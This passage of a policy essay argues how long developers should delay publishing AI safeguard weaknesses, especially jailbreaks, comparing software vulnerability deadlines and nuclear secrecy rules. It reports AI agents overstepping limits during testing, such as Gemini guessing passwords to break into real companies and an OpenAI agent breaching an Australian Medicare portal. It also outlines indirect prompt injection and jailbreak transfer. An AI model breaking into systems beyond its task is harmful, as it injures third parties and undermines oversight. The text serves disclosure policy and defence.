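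Nobody seems to have published a comparable rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, but it is probably higher than for most software flaws, because anyone with an account can search for them and many people do. Shevlane and Dafoe would not let a researcher justify publishing a jailbreak on the grounds that someone else will soon publish it, because every researcher could use the same excuse. They suggest asking what decision the whole field should make.

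### How long the weakness stays open

A flaw in ordinary software can stay open for months because someone has to write a patch and then everyone has to install it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found that creating a patch took a median of 34 days. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long public fixes to Linux took to reach Android, which is built on Linux. The median was 21.5 days for the monthly versions of Android's core software and 181 days for Google's Pixel phones, although the Pixel figure is based on only eight cases. While a fix is making its way to devices, attackers can study the public version to identify the flaw.

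Attackers are also getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers doesn't have to wait for users to install a fix. When a US government testing centre found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Anthropic took less than three weeks over Fable 5. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches jailbreaks every 24 hours, so an attacker might get only a few answers before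 a new technique stopped working. If repairs were that quick, a developer would rarely need more than a few days of secrecy.

However, it's harder to tell when a jailbreak is fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, points out that models don't have distinct exploited and unexploited states as other software does. Even Anthropic's repair for Fable 5 lets a few attempts through, and a variation on the technique might do better. A developer could therefore call a jailbreak fixed before it is, or keep it secret indefinitely by saying that the repair is incomplete.

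A weakness in a downloadable model may be permanent, because the developer can't recall the copies, any more than it could recall a stolen model. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. The second premise is certainly true in such cases, but waiting for a repair makes no sense if no repair will reach the existing copies. The choice is then between publishing and permanent secrecy. Davies found models with downloadable weights about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, so permanent secrecy often protects little.

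### Whether a jailbreak works on other models

Even a perfect repair fixes only the developer's own model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested attacks that had worked on one model against others. Many also worked there, which suggests that different companies' models could be vulnerable to the same attacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairings of 20 downloadable models. Strong jailbreaks reliably carried over between the most similar models, and sometimes between quite different ones.

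*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with more mixed results. In a competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several families of models. However, contestants could adapt a successful attack for another model, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer.

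But 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on none of the closed models, and Dziemian and colleagues published those. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI. Other researchers can likewise test whether an attack works on other models before deciding who should see it.

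A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is more dangerous to publish, since one report exposes them all, but also more dangerous to keep secret, because the other companies can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Warning them privately avoids both problems if they have a way to receive the warning. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI companies offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

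### Who would use it

Attackers ignore most published software flaws. Garrity reports that the number of flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 equaled about 1.4% of the number published in that period. Some of the listed flaws date from earlier years, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will eventually use a new one. VulnCheck (2026) gives a closer estimate of that chance, reporting that by the end of 2025 attackers had used about 1% of the flaws published that year.

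The 1.4% figure is down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number of exploited flaws still rose by 10% on the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Of the 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI, 14 are known to have been exploited, which is about the same rate as for the rest.

Published attack code often goes unused. VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of 2025's flaws. That year, the firm added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, and about 420 of them (47.7%) had 2025 identifiers. Even if all 420 were among the 10,480 flaws with attack code, attackers exploited only about 4% of those flaws, partly because much of the code didn't work.

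These percentages are a poor guide to jailbreaks. Many software flaws are in obscure programs, and attackers prefer popular targets they can reach over the internet. For example, a third of the flaws that VulnCheck listed in early 2026 were in systems for managing websites. Leading AI models are also very popular and easy to reach over the internet.

A jailbreak can also be very easy to use. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. If using a jailbreak only takes copying and pasting, that zone includes almost everyone who wants one and can't find their own. The share of published jailbreaks that get used is therefore probably far above 1.4%.

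Most of those people won't cause a disaster. Someone who gets a model to discuss a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and few people want to kill at random. FAR.AI notes in its post that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. If a weaker model gives equally useful help, a jailbreak for a stronger one adds little. It adds more when the stronger model can provide information that the weaker one can't.

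### Four weaknesses compared

The same questions give different answers for different kinds of weakness:

| | Software bug | Gap in a plant's fence | Jailbreak | Gap in weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can attackers find it themselves?** | Often, by testing their own copy | Rarely without visiting the site | Often, though at a high cost for the best-defended models | Rarely from outside; more easily with inside help |
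| **How long does it stay open?** | Weeks or months | Briefly, if a guard covers it | Days or weeks on a hosted model; possibly for good on a downloaded one | Usually briefly after discovery |
| **Who can use it?** | Anyone with working attack code | People willing to attack a guarded site | Almost anyone with access to the model | Skilled intruders and insiders |
| **Which defenders does a report help?** | Everyone who uses the software | Plants with the same equipment | Developers of similar models | Developers with similar storage |
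| **Can the owner undo the harm?** | Sometimes, by restoring systems | Not after a release of radiation | It can block further use but not take back an answer | Not once someone has copied the weights |

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the gap in weight security, until the company closes it. Attackers are unlikely to know about the gap, one successful attack does permanent damage, and few outsiders need the details. But the company can usually close the gap quickly, so the secrecy can be brief. The same reasoning applies to the fence, except that an attacker has to go there in person.

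The jailbreak is harder to classify. Attackers can search for it as easily as for a software bug, which weakens the case for secrecy. But a hosted model's developer can fix it for everyone at once, which makes a short delay before publication more worthwhile. Users of a hosted model also don't need a public warning to install a patch, as software users may.

### When waiting does more harm than publishing

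There is direct evidence that publishing software flaws helps attackers. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had only limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks came sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, though their total volume didn't change. The speed still matters because an early attack is more likely to come before the flaw is fixed.

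Publishing a jailbreak can speed up the fix and still increase total harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher has privately reported a universal jailbreak and must decide whether to publish the technique now or wait for the developer to fix it. While the jailbreak is secret, the few attackers who find it themselves do 1 unit of harm a day. After publication, attackers do 10 units a day. The developer needs 10 days to fix it in secret, or 8 if publication speeds up the work. Waiting leads to 10 × 1 = 10 units of harm, and publishing leads to 8 × 10 = 80.

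| Invented case | Harm per day, secret | Harm per day, published | Days to fix, secret | Days to fix, published | Total if secret | Total if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt developer** | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| **Developer that stalls until the public finds out** | 1 | 10 | 200 | 8 | 200 | 80 |
| **Jailbreak that most attackers already know** | 5 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 50 | 48 |

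Publishing does less harm than waiting when it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it multiplies the daily harm. With the prompt developer, publishing makes the repair 1.25 times as fast but the daily harm ten times as great, so waiting is better. With the slow developer, publishing makes the repair 25 times as fast, so publishing is better. Publishing becomes the better option when a secret repair would take more than 80 days. In the last case, the two options are almost equal because attackers learn so little from the report.

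The seriousness of the jailbreak doesn't affect which option causes less harm, because if each unit of harm were a thousand times worse, both totals would be too. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. A dangerous jailbreak is therefore a reason to estimate the numbers carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify silence.

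Waiting can lose almost all of its advantage when other developers have the same weakness. Suppose three rivals of the prompt developer have it. If nobody warns them, each stays exposed for 100 days at 1 unit a day, which brings the total for secrecy to 310. Publication exposes all four companies to 10 units a day for 8 days, for a total of 320. But if someone privately warns all four and each fixes the problem in 10 days, the total is only 40.

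The daily harm under secrecy is the hardest number to estimate, since attackers who find a jailbreak don't announce it. A developer that hosts its own model and keeps records of its use can search those records for signs of the technique. This gives the developer better evidence than most software companies have, but it also has a commercial interest in concluding that nobody used the jailbreak.

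### How secrecy lets weaknesses last

The strongest case for openness is that secrecy removes much of the pressure to fix weaknesses. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) explains why a company may leave a known weakness unfixed. If terrorists attacked a chemical plant, its owner would pay to rebuild it but probably wouldn't pay for all of the neighbours' medical care or the damage to the local economy. The owner therefore spends less on protection than society would want. An AI developer has a similar incentive, because most victims of a biological or cyber attack wouldn't be its customers. Publicity can change this by making the weakness expensive for the company before anyone attacks.

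In Shapiro and Siegel's view, publishing information about nuclear plant security gave attackers something useful but still helped to improve security. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC revised its description of the attackers that plants must be ready to defeat. It left out certain weapons considered a threat in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought they would cost too much to defend against. Shapiro and Siegel credit a series of public GAO reports with a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. They admit that a reader could use some of the public material to infer how many attackers a plant was preparing for.

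Shapiro and Siegel also cite power companies, which began seriously stockpiling spare parts for vulnerable substations only after many articles had pointed out the danger. In another of their examples, from 2005, two researchers who had briefed government and industry months earlier wanted to publish an analysis of how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The US health department tried to stop them. Shapiro and Siegel point out that its objection made sense only if the dairy industry still hadn't fixed the problem.

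Secrecy also excludes people who might find a better defence. Researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade a US border system by degrading their prints. The researchers proposed taking more prints from anyone whose first ones were poor. This change would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked, so it came close to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard. *Strictly Confidential*, an article from CISAC, Stanford's international security centre, argues that officials who restrict information cut themselves off from this kind of outside help.

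The people who decide what to withhold have little reason to withhold less. Swire argued that government agencies and companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society. When Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, 67% said the use of labels to restrict unclassified information had increased since 2000, and only five people said it had decreased.

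In making the case for openness, Shapiro and Siegel chose examples in which publicity worked, and they don't count the times when it achieved nothing or helped an attacker. Most of their examples also involve weaknesses that someone had known about and neglected. Such examples support publication when a developer has ignored a warning, but they are much weaker evidence for publishing a jailbreak that a researcher reported yesterday. Putting pressure on a company also doesn't usually require publishing the technique, only the news that a serious weakness exists and how long the company has known about it.

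Without those facts, outsiders can't distinguish the fast developer in the calculation from the slow one. Both would say they were working on a repair and publication would help attackers. The slow developer's claims could remain true for years, as they did at Oconee, while the harm from secrecy grew.

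## Delayed publication

Most Safeguards Information (SGI) has no expiry date, but schedules for nuclear shipments do. They are kept secret because anyone who knew when used reactor fuel would leave a plant could plan an ambush. Under section 73.22, as published by FindLaw, a schedule stops being SGI ten days after the last shipment of a current series. If a plant ships fuel on 3, 17 and 31 March, the schedule for all three shipments loses its protection on 10 April. The protection presumably covers the whole series because the first two dates could help someone predict the third.

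Any delay needs a defined end. The report can come out once the developer has fixed the weakness, on a set date (such as 90 days after the discovery) whether or not the weakness is fixed, or at whichever comes first. The shipment rule resembles the first option, because the danger has passed by the time the secrecy ends. But shipments normally finish on schedule, whereas a weakness in an AI safeguard can stay open for as long as its developer neglects it.

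### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have used deadlines for years to deal with companies that neglect their flaws. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and waits before telling the public. The process usually has five steps:

1. The finder sends the company enough detail to reproduce the flaw and states when the details will become public.
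2. The company acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real. OpenAI, for example, aims to acknowledge reports about its own systems within three business days.
3. The company writes and tests a patch. If other companies' products have the same flaw, the finder or a coordinating body warns them too.
4. The company releases the patch, and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the details, often with an identifier from CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws.

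Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* leads to these publication dates, counted from the day the team reports the flaw:

| What the company does | When the details come out |
|---|---|
| **Patches on day 47** | Day 77 |
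| **Patches on day 83** | Day 113 |
| **Patches on day 100, after getting a grace period** | Day 120 |
| **Has no patch by day 90 and no grace period** | Day 90 |
| **Has no patch by day 7 for a flaw that attackers are already using, and no grace period** | Day 7 |

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find software flaws work with the affected companies, has traditionally waited 45 days before publishing a flaw, whether or not a patch exists by then.

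The publication date has to be fixed at the start because the company controls how quickly it writes the patch. If publication waited for the patch, a company could postpone bad news by assigning fewer engineers to it. With a fixed date, a slow company risks having the details come out while its customers are still exposed. The finder also doesn't have to judge the company's excuses for a late patch.

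Companies met the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws that Project Zero reported, according to *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*, a Security Magazine article about a 2020 change to the rules. The figure comes from Google, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, so we can't tell how much the deadline sped up the fixes. The figure does suggest that 90 days is long enough to fix nearly all the flaws the team finds.

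The current rule awkwardly gives companies that patch slowly a longer period of confidentiality. A flaw patched on day 10 is described publicly on day 40, while one patched on day 90 stays confidential until day 120. The 2020 version avoided this by publishing on day 90 regardless of when the patch arrived, but a patch released on day 89 would have left users only a day to install it before publication.

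Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the change as a trial, wrote that each notice would give the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, for example, lists several flaws in Apple software that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The team withholds technical details and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw, as iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* explains.

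An AI regulator could copy this notice almost unchanged. The residents of Erwin had no such notice. With one, the public would know that a report exists and when to expect it, while an attacker would learn little.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union now sets legal deadlines for some reports, but these go to authorities rather than the public. The reporting duties in its Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They apply to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software and connected devices. A manufacturer must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in its product that it knows a malicious actor is exploiting.

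ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a corrective measure, such as a patch, becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

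A slow repair therefore can't postpone the two early reports, but it can postpone the final report on a vulnerability. If the deadline is read literally, a manufacturer that never produced a patch or other corrective measure would never have to submit that final report. The deadline for severe incidents avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a repair.

The manufacturer files its reports through a single online platform, and they go first to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team must normally pass them on without delay to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available.

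The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out the exceptional circumstances in which the first team to receive a report may hold it back. The team can delay all or part of a report because the information is sensitive, but only for as long as strictly necessary, according to Springlex's *Article 3 Terms and conditions for applying cybersecurity-related grounds* (2026), an unofficial copy of the text. It can also withhold a report from one national team, or stop using the platform if a cybersecurity incident has affected it. Such an incident is a serious worry because the platform collects reports of weaknesses that attackers are already using and that often have no patch yet. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, calls this collection an extraordinary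 target.

The regulation's introduction, reproduced by Europalov, describes cases in which a team withholds the details and ENISA learns only that a manufacturer has filed a notification, what kind of product and exploit it concerns, and that someone has invoked security grounds. A second body then knows that details are being withheld and can ask about them later. But "strictly necessary" doesn't specify a number of days, so the delay could last a long time if nobody asks.

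None of the three findings in the earlier example would trigger the duty based on what the developer knows so far, even if the Act covered its product. The developer has no evidence that an attacker has used the jailbreak or the gap in its weight security, and it has already ended the filter outage.

### When a jailbreak counts as fixed

Everyone can agree on when the developer has repaired the weights gap. An engineer corrects the setting, a colleague tries to reach the files and fails, and the access records show whether an intruder got in during the three weeks. The developer should also check its other storage for the same mistake, but that shouldn't take months.

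There is no equally clear moment for a jailbreak. The developer might need only an hour to block the exact inputs that a researcher reported, but publishing the technique then would be too early, because an attacker could get around the block by rewording the inputs. The developer could also try to remove the underlying weakness, so that no version of the technique works. It would have trouble proving that it had succeeded, because testers can always have missed a version, so if publication had to wait for complete removal, it might never happen.

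The best standard lies between these and follows from the definition of a degraded safeguard. A safeguard is fixed when it again performs as well as the developer has claimed, including against variations on the reported technique. Suppose a developer has claimed that its biological-misuse filter stops 95% of attempts by skilled testers, but a reported jailbreak succeeds 80% of the time. If engineers block the reported inputs and reworded versions still succeed half the time, the filter isn't fixed. If they then train a new classifier and the reworded versions succeed only 4% of the time, the filter meets the claim again.

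The testers should use variations that the engineers haven't seen. Otherwise the engineers could train the classifier on the test, and the result would be a poor guide to how well it stops a new attacker. For the same reason, someone outside the company should run the test. The 99% figure for the new Fable 5 classifier is the right kind of measurement, but it comes from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the model.

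A developer could also end the mismatch between its claim and the filter's actual strength by lowering the claim, for example by announcing that the filter stops only half of skilled attempts. The developer would have to do this publicly, so customers would at least find out how weak the filter was.

A variation may also defeat the new classifier a month later. Software researchers have had the same trouble with incomplete patches, which Google's Project Zero used to handle inconsistently. Under its 2020 rules, Project Zero tells the company about the incomplete fix and adds the details to the existing report, which may already be public. The company doesn't get a new deadline. The same approach would stop an AI developer from extending its deadline with a series of weak patches. It would need some limit, because a new jailbreak deserves its own deadline even if it affects the same filter.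 One possible test is whether someone who had read the first report could have produced the new inputs without much further work.

Record-keeping is also less developed for jailbreaks than for software flaws. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning CVE identifiers and asks people to report them through separate channels. Without a common identifier, an outsider would struggle to connect the original report of a jailbreak, the fix, and the variation that later got around the fix.

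### How waiting for a fix can become permanent

If publication must wait only for a fix, the company that publication would embarrass controls the timing, even when "fix" is well defined. The company can keep finding variations that it wants to block first, and for a downloadable model the repair may never be complete. The nuclear rule on uncorrected defects also sets no latest date for publication, but the NRC requires plants to put temporary protection in place until they finish the repair.

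In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, a secret jailbreak causes 1 unit of harm a day, a published one causes 10, and a developer takes 8 days to fix a jailbreak after publication. To see what a deadline adds, suppose the rule allows publication of the technique on the day of the fix or on day 30, whichever comes first.

| Type of developer | Publish at once | Wait for the fix only | Fix or day 30 |
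|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixes it in 10 days** | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| **Would take 200 days, but meets a deadline** | 80 | 200 | 30 |
| **Would take 200 days and ignores the deadline** | 80 | 200 | 110 |

The deadline has no downside for the prompt developer. It helps most with a developer that could have acted sooner, cutting the harm from 200 units to 30. With a developer that ignores the deadline, the harm is 30 units before publication and 80 afterwards, which is worse than publishing at once but much better than waiting 200 days. A regulator often won't know at the start which kind of developer it is dealing with, but the combined rule does reasonably well with all three.

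The numbers don't cover a fourth developer, one that works hard and still can't fix the jailbreak in time. Publishing the technique on day 30 would then put the public at risk without speeding up the repair. Project Zero accepts that risk for ordinary software, presumably because a deadline with many exceptions would soon stop working. A jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon is different, because a patch can't undo an attack. For such a jailbreak, publication at the deadline should include the company's name, the dates and the fact that the repair has failed, but not the working inputs.

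Ninety days would usually be too long for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because users have no patch to install. The Fable 5 repair took less than three weeks, so a 30-day limit would leave time for a harder repair and for rivals to test their own models. The developer of a downloadable model would need only a short delay, to warn companies that have built products on it.

### One fault, four announcements

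In 2026 four leading developers learned of the same problem at about the same time and told the public on different dates. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran exercises in May that accidentally gave models access to the internet. Google's Gemini model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three real companies' systems, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

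Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were public by the end of August, but Google did not confirm its own until 18 September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the four separate disclosures to what Irregular now describes as a single issue.

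A short silence could have protected the companies that Gemini broke into, because they needed time to change their passwords and remove the exposed credentials. Google says it contacted them, and such changes normally take days at most. Irregular had also finished its own repairs by mid-September, "weeks ago" in its spokesperson's words, so the silence no longer seems to have been protecting anyone by then.

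Google's explanation was different: it felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It may have been right about the law, since no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. But if so, only an outsider's questions would have led it to disclose them. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google told the public only when the Wall Street Journal asked it for comment.

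The separate announcements also made the cause harder to understand. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would raise questions about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test system raises questions about managing a supplier. Reporters had linked three of the incidents to Irregular in August, but the full pattern became clear only after Google's confirmation. If Irregular and the four developers had agreed to publish on the same date in August, they could have explained the shared fault together.

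### OpenAI's month before telling Australia

OpenAI's delay in Australia did more obvious harm, because it kept the news from the people who could close the hole. On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and evaluation. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

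| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| **11 September** | Services Australia's staff notice the email in a daily check |
| **15 September** | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real |

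OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. But for at least 29 days, it knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. The delay gave OpenAI time to complete its internal investigation, but it could have warned the owner while it investigated. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

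The choice of inbox added another day and a half of delay. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* generally follows the recipient's own reporting procedure, which makes sense when a researcher has only found a flaw. Here OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to get in, so Services Australia needed to investigate a breach as well as write a patch. A phone call to the agency's security chief would have been more appropriate.

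Once Services Australia had the warning, there was a good reason to delay telling the public, because an announcement could have drawn attackers to the portal before the agency secured it. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They may have been concerned partly about the unfinished repair and partly about politics, but only the repair justified further delay.

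OpenAI applied a single delay to both notifying the owner of the affected system and publishing the report. The case shows why a disclosure rule needs a separate deadline for each. The owner should hear about the problem within a day or so, even if the facts are incomplete, while the public report can wait until the repair or the final date.

### OpenAI's 6- and 12-day targets

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI announced target times for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI intends to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation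 within 12. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, will take longer. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

These targets are fast, and they don't depend on a repair, so a slow repair alone wouldn't postpone publication. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the targets might not have helped Australia, because the breach involved a third party and a long investigation. It would probably have gone on the slower track, where neither target applies. OpenAI may issue an early notice before it finishes an investigation, but it hasn't promised to do so in every case.

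The targets also depend on how the company classifies a case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks about an incident involving a wiki and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had regarded the wiki incident as a research finding rather than a security problem. Its new framework should make that distinction matter less, but OpenAI still classifies its own cases. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, starts its deadlines when a company becomes aware of an incident and allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

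OpenAI also allows itself to delay publishing the details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations. An unfixed flaw in someone else's system is a good reason to wait. "Legal" could mean a court order, but it could also mean a lawyer's fear that OpenAI will be sued, and a delay for that reason protects only OpenAI. The company should therefore state the reason for each delay and the date it will reconsider.

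### Dates for the three findings

Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes its three discoveries on Monday 1 March 2027. The filter that was off for three hours in February is already working. Engineers correct the access control on the model weights on 2 March. The jailbreak is harder, and a new classifier goes into use on 19 March. With a 30-day limit, the three triggers would give these dates:

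| | Fix only | Calendar date only | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter outage** | 1 March | 31 March | 1 March |
| **Weights gap** | 2 March | 31 March | 2 March |
| **Jailbreak, if the classifier passes the test** | 19 March | 31 March | 19 March |
| **Jailbreak, if variations still get through** | No date | 31 March | 31 March |

The developer needs a little time after the earliest dates to write a useful report, and OpenAI's targets are a reasonable guide to how much. Six business days would put the outage report on 9 March. The weights gap needs a minor investigation, because the developer has to search three weeks of access records for signs of an intruder. Twelve business days would put that report on 17 March. Delaying either report until 31 March would not protect anyone.

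The jailbreak report could appear on 19 March if the classifier passes and no other company's model has the same weakness. If a rival's model has it, publishing the technique then would expose the rival's users, so the technique should stay unpublished until the rival has fixed the weakness or until 31 March. This works only if someone warns the rival at the start. By 8 March, the developer should also publish a notice like Project Zero's that names the developer and the model and gives the 31 March deadline.

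If variations of the jailbreak still work on 31 March, the developer should publish everything except the details that would help someone use it. The developer could ask to withhold those details for another 30 days, until 30 April, but a regulator or another outside body should decide. The developer would have to show what it had tried since 1 March and why it expected the next repair to work.

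## Redacted publication

If variations of the jailbreak still work on 31 March, the developer in the example has to publish its report without the details that would help someone use the jailbreak. An editor has to cut enough to avoid helping attackers without making the report so vague that it could describe almost any failure at any company.

### What redaction can separate

An attacker mostly wants the technique and the location of the weakness, while other readers mostly want the severity, duration, cause and company's name. In a jailbreak report, the technique may be a page of inputs, which an editor can delete while keeping the dates. The NRC eventually did something similar with its reports on the Erwin plant, removing little more than building identifiers.

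The separation fails when a component's name is specific enough to work as a hint. "A weakness in our biological-misuse filter" reveals little, because attackers already expect leading models to have such a filter and already test it. But if the report names the one type of uploaded file the filter doesn't check, a competent attacker knows what to upload. The cause can reveal just as much. "We never trained the filter on this kind of request" is close to an instruction, whereas nobody can exploit the news that an engineer forgot to switch a filter back on.

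An editor can often avoid giving attackers a hint by being less specific, for example by writing "a camera" in place of "the camera on the north fence". However, a security manager at another plant then cannot tell which spot to check. A withheld detail is much less useful to an attacker once the developer has fixed the weakness, so each redaction should have a date for reviewing it.

### The mosaic problem

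The editor also has to consider what readers can find elsewhere. Suppose the jailbreak report withholds the component but mentions that the developer attempted a repair on 19 March. Suppose also that the developer's release notes for that date announce a change in how the model handles one type of file. Neither document describes the weakness, but someone who reads both would know to look for it in how the model handles those files.

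The NRC studied this problem in 2005. It had earlier had to negotiate with the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, over the public version of an Academy report on storing used reactor fuel. In March the commissioners asked for a task force on how freedom-of-information law applies to security material. They particularly wanted to know how far the agency could withhold harmless-looking pieces of information because of what they reveal together. Eight weeks later, Karen Cyr, the agency's general counsel, and Luis Reyes, its executive director for operations, sent them the *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (Cyr and Reyes, 2005).

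The task force found that courts accept the mosaic argument. One court let the customs service withhold a company's sales figures because a reader could combine them with other data to work out the company's production costs. The pieces of information don't have to be in the same document, and an agency doesn't need conclusive proof that combining them would compromise anything. But it generally can't use the argument to withhold information readily available to the public. The task force also understood that agencies across the government used the argument sparingly.

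One objection is that the idea has no natural limit, because almost any fact about a plant becomes useful to an attacker when combined with enough others. The person requesting a document also can't rebut the agency's claim, because she doesn't know which other facts the agency has in mind. The exception for public information is narrower than it sounds, because the task force would let the NRC withhold facts that were once public but have become hard to find, such as those in obscure journals.

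The NRC's behaviour supports the objection. The agency adopted the blanket Erwin policy in response to a mosaic concern, and Reyes was among the officials involved. Only nine months later, the task force described the argument as little used.

The rules for classified information, which Cyr and Reyes quote, do set a limit. Officials may classify a compilation only if it reveals a connection that the separate pieces don't, and that connection must itself meet the test for secrecy. An official therefore has to identify the secret, not just say that the pieces might be useful to someone.

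An AI regulator could enforce that limit by requiring the editor to record, confidentially, which other documents matter and what protected fact they would reveal. For the jailbreak report, a two-line record would name the release notes for 19 March and the type of file. From that, the editor could see that a much smaller cut is possible, leaving out the day of the attempted repair but keeping the month. If the editor can't fill in the record, the passage should stay in.

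The task force also described a habit that made the NRC withhold more than it needed to. When staff screened documents for the public archive, they generally posted the whole document or none of it. They reviewed a document line by line only if someone filed a freedom-of-information request, because the law then required them to release everything that wasn't exempt. This saves work, but people can hardly request a document they don't know exists, as the residents of Erwin found. AI reports should be redacted line by line from the start, without waiting for a request.

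The task force recognized that withholding information can also be dangerous. It gave the example of evacuation routes. Terrorists could use them, but an emergency plan may fail to protect people who have never seen it.

### California's rule on redactions

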